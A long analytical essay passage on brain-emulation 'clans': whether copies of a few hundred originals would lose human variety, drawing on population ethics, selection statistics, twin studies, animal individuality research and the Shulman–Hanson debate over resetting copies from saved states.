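The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. An online essay, *The Reified Referent*, develops this objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person gets a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world, yet the Saturation View ranks the first world higher. The essay argues that only an imaginary onlooker could benefit from the difference.

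MacAskill replied that Variety is better because of the pattern of value in the world, and that a rule against such claims would also exclude any value that art, knowledge or nature might have beyond benefiting people. Returning to choices within a life, he argued that a person who chooses varied experiences over endless repetition of the best one makes some of her future moments worse than they could have been, but that this is no real ground for complaint because her life as a whole is richer.

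That reply requires treating different people as if they were moments in one person's life, which is hard to accept for strangers. It is easier to accept for members of a clan, who share a past and may think of themselves as one extended person. The draft speculates that experiences might reduce one another's value only across lives that are psychologically continuous, as a person's earlier and later selves are. On that version, another copy of the lawyer would count for less because she would be, to some degree, more of the same life.

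### Dependence on distant others

If near-duplicates are worth less, the value of a new life depends on who else exists, including people it will never affect. Critics of such theories ask why the welfare of the ancient Egyptians should bear on whether it is good to create somebody today. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* raises this objection against a different theory, which adds up the average welfare in each period of history. The paper argues that splitting history into periods avoids only the most literal form of the objection, because the value of adding a life still depends on seemingly irrelevant facts about other lives.

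MacAskill answers that only similar experiences matter on his view, and that any one experience affects a tiny part of the landscape, so the Egyptians would rarely make a difference. If somebody had already created trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, he thinks it would be quite natural to take this into account and create something new instead.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) estimates that the background population of other lives is more than a thousand times larger than the present human population, even if only mammals count and each is weighted by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons. On the Saturation View, a mouse's experiences would lower the value of human ones only if the two were similar enough.

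An infinite universe poses a further problem for the theory. If Bostrom is right that it would contain every possible human brain state, then every human part of the landscape may already be full. In the simplest version of the theory, nothing good that happened there could then add any value, and MacAskill concedes that we may well live in such a world. He leans towards a version in which another good life still makes the world infinitesimally better. But losing everyone except a thousand originals might then make the world only infinitesimally worse, so a varied future could still rank above a world of clans, but not by a large amount.

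### Measuring similarity

No one knows how to measure the distance between two experiences. MacAskill suggests treating types and distances, for now, "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", where an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that if theorists choose these structures to fit their intuitions, the results will repeat those intuitions. This is a fair criticism of any precise verdict about clans, though ethicists commonly adjust their principles to fit judgements about cases.

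The verdict also depends on how finely the map divides experiences. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *The Saturation View* argued that there may be no limit to how complicated a computation can be, and so no limit to the number of distinct experiences. If enough of them are far apart on the map, value adds up as it does on the total view, and the clans lose nothing through repetition. If the map is so coarse that a million uncopied people fall into only 1,000 types, their world is worth 909 in the example, the same as the world of a thousand clans. The clans lose a lot only if the map is fine enough to separate most people but too coarse to separate most members of a clan.

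Kent worries about how people might use such a map. If similar lives can count for less, somebody could argue that a group of living people is worth less than a random sample of the same size. He warns that such arguments could be thinly coded attempts to dehumanise a disfavoured group, and suggests treating any two presently existing people as infinitely far apart. This protects everybody alive today, but once emulations existed, members of a clan could ask for the same protection, and it would be hard to refuse them without saying that some people matter less because of their ancestry.

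### Suffering that saturates

MacAskill regards suffering as the strongest argument against his own view. Suppose that a million members of one clan are suffering in almost exactly the same way, each with a welfare of −1. Under the function used above, adding a second million would make the world worse by only 0.00005. Adding one happy life of a new type, with a welfare of 1, would make it better by 0.0099, nearly 200 times as much. According to the theory, creating the happy person and the second million sufferers together would therefore improve the world. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

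Such a case would be most likely to arise in copy clans, because someone who mistreated one saved state could produce any number of similar victims. A discount is much harder to accept for suffering than for happiness, because the millionth victim suffers as much as the first and the existence of the others is no comfort to her.

One alternative is to let suffering add up without limit. But then a minuscule chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia, and MacAskill doesn't want such tiny probabilities to decide what people should do. He argues that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get will have a similar problem if it also requires maximising expected value. The best he can offer is to set the limit so far away that further suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies.

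In his follow-up post, MacAskill responded to a related complaint from several readers, who denied that many different tortures are worse than the same total amount of one torture. He replied that his theory could treat all suffering as a single type, so that variety made no difference. That answers those readers, but as long as there is a ceiling on total badness, further suffering of every kind would still add little to it once there was enough suffering of any kind.

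### When the loss would be an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines existential risk to include permanent and drastic losses of potential as well as extinction. If variety has value in itself, a thousand thriving clans could therefore be an existential catastrophe even though nobody in them was unhappy. In his follow-up post, MacAskill describes a similar case, in which many future beings each try to make their own lives as good as possible and all settle on the same life or the same few experiences. Each may have chosen well for itself, but together they could cause "a huge loss of value". He compares variety to a public good, which everybody might want but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. A clan deciding whether to make one more copy would face the same problem, because one copy barely changes overall variety.

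Whether the loss would be drastic depends on how much the copies differ and how value is counted. In the worked example, a thousand clans of duplicates lose about 91% of the value of a million different people, which is surely drastic. If each clan's members spread over 100 types, the loss is 8%, which most people would probably consider serious but not catastrophic. On the total view, similarity causes no loss, and copying the lawyer could even be a gain if she enjoys life more than the average person.

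The size of the loss also depends on what else the future might have contained. MacAskill thinks that even a wide range of human-derived lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out all forms of life that are not much like ours. If so, eight billion distinct people would also miss most of that value, and a thousand clans that created many new kinds of mind could achieve more of it than an uncopied humanity that did not.

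Clans that had kept everyone's scans, or had learned to design new minds, could restore much of the lost variety if they wanted to. But if selection had left only people content with the company of their own clans, they might keep the scans indefinitely without running them.

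## How much human variety a few hundred originals would carry

How much a world of clans loses through sameness depends partly on who the originals are. Three hundred people could cover a wide range of temperaments and beliefs, or all be rather alike. No single number measures their variety, but simple statistics can answer parts of the question once we know how the originals are chosen. Random choice is the easiest case to analyze, and it gives a baseline for judging the choices that employers would make.

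### Choosing at random

Suppose that somebody picks n people at random from the whole world, and that a fraction p of all people have some trait, such as red hair or a particular religion. As in the lottery for places in the scanner, the chance that none of the n people has it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for several sizes of group:

| Share of people with the trait | Missing from 40 originals | Missing from 300 originals | Missing from 1,000 originals |
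|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.5% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 74% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 97% | 90% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of including a trait requires about 3/p originals, where p is the share of people who have it. So 300 originals are enough for any trait found in at least one person in a hundred, but they would probably include nobody with a trait found in one in a thousand. If one such person did get in and all the clans were the same size, the trait would become more than three times as common, going from one person in 1,000 to one in 300.

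Choosing the originals at random also leaves out the extremes. Many human traits roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and statisticians measure its spread in standard deviations. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. If the curve held even at the extremes, the highest scorer among eight billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, while the highest among 300 would typically be about 2.9 above.

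The copied population would lose an even larger share of the combinations of traits. Suppose psychologists describe people by 30 independent traits and record only whether each person is above or below average on each. That gives more than a billion possible combinations, and 300 originals can cover at most 300 of them. Real traits are correlated, so the number of distinct combinations is smaller, but a group could easily include shy people and reckless people without including anyone who was both.

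### Common variation survives and rare variation doesn't

Geneticists face the same problem when they start a new population of an endangered species. Under the same 1/(2N) rule as for the elephant seals, a random group of 300 founders loses on average only 0.17% of the expected heterozygosity (the chance that two copies of a gene differ), and a group of forty loses 1.25%. Because clans copy exactly, they would lose this variety only once.

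The number of variants of a gene can fall much further than heterozygosity. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, describe an immune gene in Magellanic penguins. Researchers found 45 variants of it in 50 breeding pairs. Two birds chosen at random would keep 75% of the heterozygosity on average, but they could carry at most four of the 45 variants, because each bird has two copies of the gene.

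Three hundred people chosen at random would carry most of the common gene variants but miss many of the rare ones. Each person has two copies of most genes, so the chance that n people all lack a variant is (1 − p)²ⁿ, where p is the variant's share of all copies of that gene in the population. A variant that makes up one copy in 100 would be missing from 300 people only about 0.2% of the time, but one that makes up one copy in 1,000 would be missing 55% of the time.

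Rare variants can matter later, even though few individuals carry them. Allendorf and colleagues explain why with two imaginary flocks of birds about to be released into the wild. In one flock, half the copies of a gene give 1 unit of flying endurance and half give 1.1. In the other, 99% give 1 unit and 1% give 1.2. The first flock's endurance improves faster at the start because natural selection has more variation to work on, but the second's can eventually rise higher if the flock doesn't lose the rare variant by chance. *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation*, a follow-up paper, describes this as the difference between adapting "quickly" and adapting "well".

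Something similar could be true of minds, though they aren't genes. A few hundred randomly chosen originals would have enough variety to cope with ordinary changes, but they might not include the rare person whose way of thinking suits a problem nobody has met before.

### Choosing the most productive

According to the Reason review, Hanson thinks even a few hundred originals would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the emulation economy needs. But an economy may need much less variation than humanity has, and employers wouldn't choose the originals at random.

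Suppose that they rank all eight billion people on one normally distributed trait, such as productivity in office work, and copy the top 1,000. Everyone chosen is at least 5.2 standard deviations above average, and their own average is about 5.3. They are bunched so closely together that only about 3% of the trait's original variance remains. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Other traits change much less in spread, but their averages move. If a second trait has a correlation r with the one employers select, its average among the originals shifts by 5.3r standard deviations, and it keeps 1 − 0.97r² of its variance:

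| Correlation with the selected trait | Variance kept | Shift in the average | Share of today's people whom the average original outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.5 standard deviations | 70% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.6 standard deviations | 95% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 2.7 standard deviations | 99.6% |

If conscientiousness had a modest correlation of 0.3 with productivity, two originals would differ in conscientiousness almost as much as two random people do now. About 50 of the 1,000 originals would be less conscientious than today's average person, and only about three would come from the least conscientious sixth of humanity. Roughly a third would be more than two standard deviations above today's average, compared with one person in 44 now.

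Both sides in the dispute about docile workers could therefore be partly right. Caplan, on Econlib (2016), expected employers to copy mostly robot-like people. If docility correlated at 0.3 with what employers want, the typical emulation would be more docile than 95% of us, but there would still be plenty of variety among a few dozen clans. If the correlation were zero or negative, as Hanson's reply suggests it might be for many jobs, the typical emulation would be about as docile as the average person, or less so.

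Adding more originals reduces the shift only slowly. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.8 standard deviations for the top forty people and 1.6 for the top thousand. If a cap on copying meant that the 8,000 most productive people became originals, the shift would still be about 1.5, and with a million originals it would be 1.2. More originals would preserve more rare traits, but a government that wanted the typical emulation to resemble the typical human would have to change how the originals were chosen.

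These figures rest on three doubtful assumptions: that employers can measure everyone accurately, that they care about only one trait, and that the correlations found among ordinary people hold far out in the tail. If a head start or luck decides who gets copied, the shifts will be smaller. Employers in different trades would also want different traits. A taste for risk might help a trader and harm an accountant, so selection could bring in both very bold and very cautious people and widen the overall spread. Variety would be harder to keep in a trait that helps in nearly every job.

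### Copying a mind and cloning a genome

The essayist Gwern Branwen simulated a related case in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, notes on a world where people reproduce mainly by cloning. The program drew a million originals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and gave each of them 100 clones. It assumed a heritability of 0.5, meaning genetic differences account for half of a trait's variance.

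The clones' standard deviation was only 0.77. Their most extreme scores were about 4.1 from the average, compared with 4.6 among the originals, even though there were a hundred times as many clones. In another run, Branwen left out every original within 0.35 of the average. The standard deviation was then 0.88, and the curve had a flatter top and thinner tails. Branwen concluded that the distribution in a world of clones might look more like a square or a V than a bell curve.

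The loss of spread seems to come from a mistake in the code. The program sets the standard deviation within each clan at 1 − √0.5, or 0.29. The usual value would be √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, because it is variances that add, not standard deviations. With that value, the clones in the first run would vary exactly as much as the originals, and dropping the near-average originals would raise the standard deviation to about 1.09. Branwen speculated elsewhere in the notes that cloning might increase total variation. The corrected arithmetic supports this when selection favours unusual people, but not when everybody is cloned equally.

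Branwen imagined a world with millions or billions of originals, and accepts that variation would shrink if only a few people were cloned and none came from the tails. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about a world with 300 originals, and is more useful for showing how cloning a genome differs from copying a mind.

A clone is an identical twin born later. She starts as a baby, and her upbringing and many chance events make her different from the original. A copied emulation starts as an adult and at first resembles the original in every trait, including those that genes barely affect.

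Employers who cloned the genomes of the 1,000 most productive people would therefore get a very different population from employers who copied their minds. Unlike copying, cloning would partly undo the employers' selection in each generation. If heritability is 0.5 and the clones grow up in unrelated homes, a clone's productivity has a correlation of 0.5 with the original's, so the bottom row of the table above applies. The clones would average 2.7 standard deviations above today's people and keep 76% of the variance, while the copied adults would average 5.3 and keep 3%.

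The contrast between clones and emulations is even greater for beliefs. Branwen notes that political and religious values are only weakly heritable, so he expects clones of one person to disagree about them a good deal. A clan of emulations would start with one religion and one set of political opinions, though its members might change their minds later.

One advantage of copying over ordinary reproduction is that it would keep a person's whole combination of genes intact. Branwen discusses a hypothesis called emergenesis, which holds that some traits depend on such a combination and disappear if even a few of the genes are missing. This might explain why the children of a great leader or a genius are often very able but rarely equal their parent. However, a few hundred clans would contain only a tiny fraction of the combinations found in people alive today.

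### When a few clans are much larger than the rest

The calculations so far treat all clans as equal in size, which is unlikely. Hanson expects the leading clans to discriminate against less common ones, so most people might meet only a few dozen clans even in a world with a thousand.

The effective number of clans measures this. It is the number of equal-sized clans that would be as diverse as the actual ones:

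effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁ is the largest clan's share of the population, s₂ the next largest's, and so on. If one clan has 90% of the population and another has 10%, the effective number is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. The denominator is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to the same clan.

To apply this to a thousand clans, we need to know their sizes. Size may be inversely proportional to rank, so that the second clan is half as large as the first and the tenth is a tenth as large. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson says that today's larger cities, nations and firms roughly follow this pattern, and he expects wealth and firm sizes in the emulation economy to follow it too. He doesn't give a formula for clans, so applying this one to them is an assumption. He compares clans to consumer brands, whose sales are usually more concentrated.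 His figure for those brands roughly matches a steeper pattern, in which size is inversely proportional to the square of rank.

| Sizes of 1,000 clans | Largest clan's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Proportional to 1/rank | 13% | 34 |
| Proportional to 1/rank² | 61% | 2.5 |

Hanson guesses that no clan would have more than a third of the total. The steepest pattern exceeds that limit, so it is more plausible within one occupation than across the economy. But even if one clan had exactly a third, the effective number would be at most nine, however many other clans there were.

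In the middle case, the ten largest clans have 39% of the population and the 500 smallest share 9%. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* describes a family of effective numbers that ecologists use for species, which differ in how much weight they give to common species. Counting the clans gives 1,000. A version based on entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess a random person's clan, gives about 180. The version that squares the shares gives 34, which makes the loss sound drastic because squaring gives small clans very little weight.

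The figure of 34 helps estimate how often emulations would meet members of their own clan, and perhaps how concentrated political power would be. It is a poor guide to which kinds of people exist at all, because in a population of a trillion even the smallest of the thousand clans would have about 134 million members.

A herd of Japanese cattle shows how much variety can survive very unequal ancestry. Uemoto, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of inbreeding and genetic diversity in Japanese Shorthorn cattle*, traced the animals born between 2015 and 2018 back to 983 founders. The ten most important founders supplied about 30% of the herd's ancestry and the top thirty about 60%, so the effective number of founders was just 57. Yet this inequality alone would have reduced the herd's expected heterozygosity by only about 1%. Chance losses in later generations brought the total reduction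 to about 4%.

If employers had chosen the originals at random, a thousand clans with an effective number of 34 would lose about 1.5% by the same calculation. They would also avoid the later losses. Unequal clan sizes would do little harm to common genetic variation. They could do much more to the rest of human variety, because a rare outlook might be held by 13% of the population or by 0.013%, depending on which clan had it.

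An effective number also doesn't measure how different the clans are from one another. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* treats this as a separate part of diversity, alongside the number of types and the evenness of their sizes. Thirty-four equal clans would have the same effective number whether they were all contract lawyers from one city or came from different continents and trades. With the 1/rank pattern, two random emulations would belong to different clans 97% of the time. But if employers had chosen the originals for productivity, the two might be almost equally productive and share many of the traits that go with it.

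### Which differences a small group would capture

The evidence on personality gives some support to the idea that a few hundred people could carry most human variety. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) compared 130,602 people in 22 countries on 30 traits, including anxiety, cheerfulness and self-discipline. On average, a person's country explained only 1.8% of the variance in a trait, so about 98% of the variation was among people in the same country. Country explained the most for liberalism, at 5.3%.

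The participants were volunteers who found an English-language questionnaire online, so they may have been more alike than the populations of their countries. But other studies found a similar pattern. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust, and how they repay kindness and unkindness. Countries differed substantially, but people within each country differed even more. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) also found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most.

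People in different countries also seem to understand values in similar ways. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* looked at the everyday examples people gave of particular values. Most of the examples varied more within countries than between them, and participants could usually match examples from another country to the right value.

If this is right, a thousand random people from one country would preserve most of humanity's range in personality. Choosing people of only one sex could lose more of that range for some traits. In Kajonius and Mac Giolla's data, country explained 0.6% of the variation in emotionality and sex explained 8.3%. If far more emulations were men, as Hanson guessed early on, that imbalance might matter more for emotionality than which countries they came from.

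Attitudes and customs differ more between countries than personality does. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites research on the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects such as religion, politics and family. When the United States or China was compared with another country, differences between the countries in each pair accounted for about 10 to 20% of the variation in answers. Genetic differences between populations are usually about ten times smaller, so a group of originals could preserve nearly all common genetic variation and still miss a good deal of cultural variation.

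Small differences also add up. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained computer models to tell which of two countries a person came from, using up to 189 answers to the same survey. They tested the models on people whose answers were not used in training. The models averaged 95.5% accuracy when one of the countries was the United States and 97.8% when it was China, compared with 50% for guessing. With only ten questions about values, accuracy was 73% for the United States and Japan, 75% for the United States and China, and 82% for Japan and China.

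People's countries explain little about any one trait but are easy to identify from many traits together, because small differences add up to a distinct overall pattern. Suppose that two countries differ by an amount that explains 1.8% of the variance in each of many traits, and that the traits are normally distributed and independent. The best guess of which country someone comes from would be right only 55% of the time using one trait, 67% using ten, and 97% using 189. This is only an illustration, since real survey answers overlap and some differ far more between countries than others.

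A few hundred people from one country could therefore cover nearly the whole human range of shyness, patience or trust, but miss most of the ways those traits combine with beliefs and habits in other countries. A random sample of 300 people from the whole world would include many of the most common combinations, but miss most of those found in fewer than one person in a thousand. Employers who scanned people in a few rich cities would miss many more.

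The choice of country might matter most for religion, which was often the best clue for telling people in China from people elsewhere. According to figures that Liew and colleagues cite, about 52% of people in China had no religious affiliation in 2010, compared with 0.7% in Malaysia. A thousand random originals from China would have included around 520 such people, and a thousand from Malaysia about seven.

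## Whether copies would become different people again

The choice of originals determines how varied the clans are on the day of copying. After that, each copy lives her own life. If the members of a thousand clans all lived differently, they might eventually become far more than a thousand kinds of people.

Two commenters in an online discussion of mind uploading put numbers on their disagreement about this. Let D be all the states of mind that one person and her copies could ever reach, and let H be all the states that some human being could reach. The ratio H/D measures how much would be missing if everyone descended from that one person. One commenter guessed that the ratio was below 2, and the other guessed that it was above 100.

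The optimist expected copies to explore. Someone with plenty of time and resources might take up a religion for a while, or even live through a bereavement with a simulated person, to learn from it. A copy would have an extra reason to try something new, since there is little point in taking a path another copy is already on.

The sceptic replied that people who upload themselves want to remain who they are. An atheist wouldn't turn herself into a believer out of curiosity, so her clan would never know what it is like to have faith, or to have had it and lost it. Most people probably have dozens of convictions they would protect in the same way. People tend to change their minds when they meet somebody intelligent who disagrees with them, and a copy who mostly met other copies would rarely meet anyone like that.

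The sceptic also warned that an open-minded person who made herself rigid as an experiment might no longer want to change back. The optimist replied that such a person could set a time limit. If that were impossible, the optimist wouldn't take the risk as the only one of her kind, but she might if there were a million others. An advantage of copying is that one member of a clan can take an irreversible step while the rest stay as they were.

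The commenters mostly argued about what people would choose, but much change comes from events nobody chooses. A copied lawyer might move to another city, marry badly, lose her savings, and end up with opinions she would once have refused. So it helps to look at how much people and animals that start out alike diverge over their lives.

### Twins who grew up together and apart

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies among people today, since they start with the same genes. In 1994, Hanson claimed that identical twins raised together turn out far less alike than those raised apart. He inferred that members of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different, including in their values.

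Some older research pointed this way. *Resemblance in Appearance and the Equal Environments Assumption in Twin Studies* (Plomin, Willerman and Loehlin, 1976) describes two personality studies, from 1937 and 1962, in which identical twins raised together scored less alike than those raised apart. But the samples in this early research were small, and the differences were often not statistically significant.

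Plomin and colleagues also studied 120 pairs of identical twins, mostly toddlers, to see whether anything pushed them to become different. Mothers rated each child's personality and reported how often people mixed the twins up. If twins try to stand out from each other, or if parents exaggerate the contrast between them, the pairs that people confuse most should have the least similar ratings. A few traits showed hints of this, but none of the correlations was significant.

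A larger comparison went against Hanson's claim. *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues, 1988) compared questionnaire answers from 217 pairs of identical twins raised together and 44 pairs raised apart. Half of the separated pairs had parted by the age of about ten weeks, and they typically didn't meet again for more than 30 years. The questionnaire measured 11 traits, including aggression, self-control and attachment to traditional values. The median correlation between twins was 0.52 for pairs raised together and 0.49 for pairs raised apart, where 1 would mean identical scores and 0 would mean that twins were no more alike than strangers. The largest gap was in how much people value close relationships, where twins raised together were more alike.

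So living with a twin doesn't seem to make people much more or less alike, which counts against both the sceptic and Hanson. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), from the same Minnesota research project, reports that identical twins raised apart were also about as similar in their interests and social attitudes as those raised together. Still, twins grow up among many people who are nothing like them, while a copy might live, work and vote almost entirely among other copies.

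A correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of room for difference. If r is the correlation between twins, the typical gap between them, as a share of the gap between two strangers, is

√(1 − r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the gap is 71% of the gap between strangers. Part of this gap is noise, because people answer questionnaires inconsistently. Tellegen and colleagues guess that at most 70 to 85% of the variation in scores reflects lasting traits. Correcting for this raises the correlation to between 0.59 and 0.71 and reduces the gap to between 53% and 64% of the gap between strangers.

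Suppose the members of a clan came to differ from one another as much as identical twins do. On any one trait, humanity would then be about 1.7 times as spread out as the clan, which is close to the optimist's guess for H/D. But if people vary in nine independent traits, multiplying the spreads gives a ratio of 1.7⁹, or about 119, and the sceptic is right. This is only an illustration, because real traits overlap and people don't have every possible combination of them. But it suggests that the two commenters may have disagreed more about how many traits they were counting than about how much people change.

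The 1990 article attributed about 70% of the variation in IQ to genes. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, objects that it left out the results for separated fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. In nearly complete data published later, the IQ correlations of separated identical and fraternal twins did not differ significantly. If something other than genes made the separated twins alike, such as similar homes, then copies sent into very different surroundings might differ more than the twins did. The separated fraternal twins were clearly less alike in personality than the identical ones, with a median correlation of 0.21, but there were only 27 fraternal pairs.

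### Animals with the same genes

Biologists can control the lives of animals far more tightly than those of twins. They often use the Amazon molly, a small all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, isolated some mollies at birth and kept others with three siblings for their first one or four weeks. At seven weeks old, each of the 94 fish swam in an open tank four times. Among the fish that had been alone since birth, lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in how far they swam. Early company made no clear difference to this share. *Author Correction* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2026) fixed a mix-up in the body-size data, which didn't change either finding.

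The differences start very early. For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues put 26 genetically identical newborn mollies in identical tanks and photographed them every three seconds in daylight for ten weeks. On the first day of life, consistent differences between individuals already accounted for about 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. The gaps then widened, and a fish that was fast in its first week tended to be fast in its tenth. Laskowski and colleagues think the differences probably began before birth, perhaps through chance events in development, though they can't rule out a cause in the first few hours after birth.

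Hardship doesn't necessarily add to these differences. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) raised 107 mollies, some with the smell of a predator in their water and some without. The smell changed the fish's average behaviour but not how much they differed from one another. A crisis that struck a whole clan might likewise change its members without making them more varied.

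Findings from one unusual fish may not apply to other species. In *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026) compared ordinary crickets with crickets so inbred that they were almost genetically identical. The variance due to lasting differences in behaviour between individuals was only about a third as large among the inbred crickets, and it was close to zero in three of the five inbred lines. Sweep and colleagues suggest that strong individuality without genetic variety may be limited to species that naturally reproduce by cloning, which humans do not.

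Mice are closer relatives of ours, and their surroundings seem to affect how different genetically identical animals become. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) kept 40 genetically identical mice for 105 days in a large enclosure with toys, tunnels and four compartments, and another 40 in ordinary cages, five to a cage. The mice in the enclosure came to differ more from one another in how they explored and in how many new neurons survived in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, but not in body weight, metabolism or the distance they moved. In a similar experiment, reported in *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, differences in how widely 38 mice roamed grew over 12 weeks. The mice in each enclosure had the same toys and tunnels but used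 them differently.

The most relevant result for copies may come from fruit flies. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, tested 64 flies from each of 88 genetic lines in small Y-shaped mazes. Half the flies got a mild shock whenever they chose the green arm. Flies of the same line had grown up in the same conditions and took the test at the same moment, yet performance varied more among those that could learn to avoid a shock than among the rest. A fly's first few choices affect what it experiences next, which affects its later choices. Simulated flies behaved most like real ones when they could learn from the consequences of their actions. Copies would diverge in this way even if they started out identical.

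### Why adult copies may stay closer than twins

Twins and cloned fish have the same genes but different brains. Genetically identical flies prefer different smells, and *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* links a protein found where nerve cells connect to some of the variation in how their brains respond to smells. A faithful scan would copy the features that vary in this way, so two copies of the lawyer would begin without the differences that the mollies already had on their first day.

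The copies would also share everything the lawyer had learned by the time of the scan. Twins can acquire different friends, fears and ambitions while their personalities are still forming, but copies would start with the same profession and opinions. The copies' behaviour might also be more settled than that of the young animals in these experiments. As Laskowski's fish grew older, an individual's behaviour became a better predictor of what it would do five weeks later.

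A little evidence suggests that decades of separate adult life add very little to the differences in personality between identical twins. Plomin and colleagues compare two large studies of male identical twins, one of teenagers who still lived together and one of men of about 55, some of whom had lived apart for 35 years. The average correlation on the same personality test was 0.51 for the teenagers and 0.44 for the men. By the formula above, the typical gap between twins was 70% of the gap between strangers for the teenagers and 75% for the men.

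But this doesn't settle how fast copies would diverge. If old differences between twins fade as new ones appear, the gap between them could stay the same size for 35 years even though both people were changing a good deal. Copies, who start with no gap, would then become as different from each other as the twins are. The comparison also ends at age 55, while an emulation might live for several centuries of experienced time and work in more trades than any twin has tried.

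I think the figures for twins are a rough upper limit on how much copies would differ in the first few decades after copying. It's unclear whether they would differ more than that later.

### Starting again from a saved state

Copies can only diverge if they go on living, and a clan may have good commercial reasons not to let them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that people work much better at some times than at others. Suppose the lawyer is at her best at nine one morning, when she has slept well and just finished reading a new statute. Her clan saves her state at that moment. Whenever a lease arrives, it starts a copy from the saved state, lets her check the lease, then deletes her and runs a fresh copy on the same hardware. None of the copies gets tired or bored. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for any task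 that takes less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the clan could save a new state after a copy had learned the background.

A clan could use the same method to keep its members' loyalties from changing. It could put copies of a saved state through staged situations and inspect their software until it knew what they would do under pressure. Experience might later change their minds, but not if each copy ran only briefly. A million copies working for an hour each would live through about 114 years in total, but none would ever be more than an hour away from the state the clan tested.

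This requires people who are willing to be deleted, and Shulman thinks there are enough of them. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards thinking that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she would die. Someone who saw deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as a soldier does. Even a selfish founder who cares equally about two future copies of herself would want them to care equally about each other.

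Shulman calls clans with this willingness superorganisms. He expects them to win in an unregulated market, where even a modest advantage in productivity would let them outbid other clans for hardware. A country could ban the practice, but its economy might then fall behind a rival's within weeks. Shulman also imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might think the attack worthwhile because it could replace its dead from saved states.

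A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one person's saved mind, and replace them before their opinions had time to change. There could be one official for every resident. Shulman notes that such a government could protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny.

The same officials could also uphold treaties. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams of copies from both governments to look for banned weapons or research. The teams could return to their saved states after each visit, so neither side would need to fear that they would carry its secrets home. If enough countries joined, the result would be what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single highest level of decision-making.

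Shulman sees a serious case for building a singleton. Without one, clans might have to keep altering their own minds in risky ways to compete, until nothing was left that earlier generations would have valued. But a singleton with bad values could make those values permanent. He therefore suggests choosing and testing the earliest emulations with great care, since their characters might set the direction for everyone after them.

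### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that, among other objections, constant resetting would destroy innovation. If one copy of the lawyer spends a year on shipping contracts and another spends it on divorces, there may be no easy way to merge them into one lawyer who is good at both. The clan would lose what they learned if it reset them both, and a single copy who is fairly good at everything may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

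This is a strong objection to a clan with only one saved state. But Shulman allows for new saved states after training, and a clan could keep a separate one for each speciality. It would have to check that the shipping lawyers and the divorce lawyers still agreed on what mattered to the clan. If the checks worked, its members would become more varied in their knowledge but keep much the same goals.

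Hanson doubts that the checks would be easy. He argues that a mind's values may not be stored separately from everything else in it, so parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may also develop different values. Animals and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups such as teams or firms, but much less in nations or species, and even people with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. He adds that human minds already suit loyal teams quite well, and that making them suit such teams better might weaken other abilities, such as mental agility.

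These points weaken the step from a successful clan to a single world order more than they weaken the idea of resetting itself. In Hanson's examples, the members of a group differ from the beginning or have years to drift apart, whereas a copy who lasts an hour has little time to develop values of her own.

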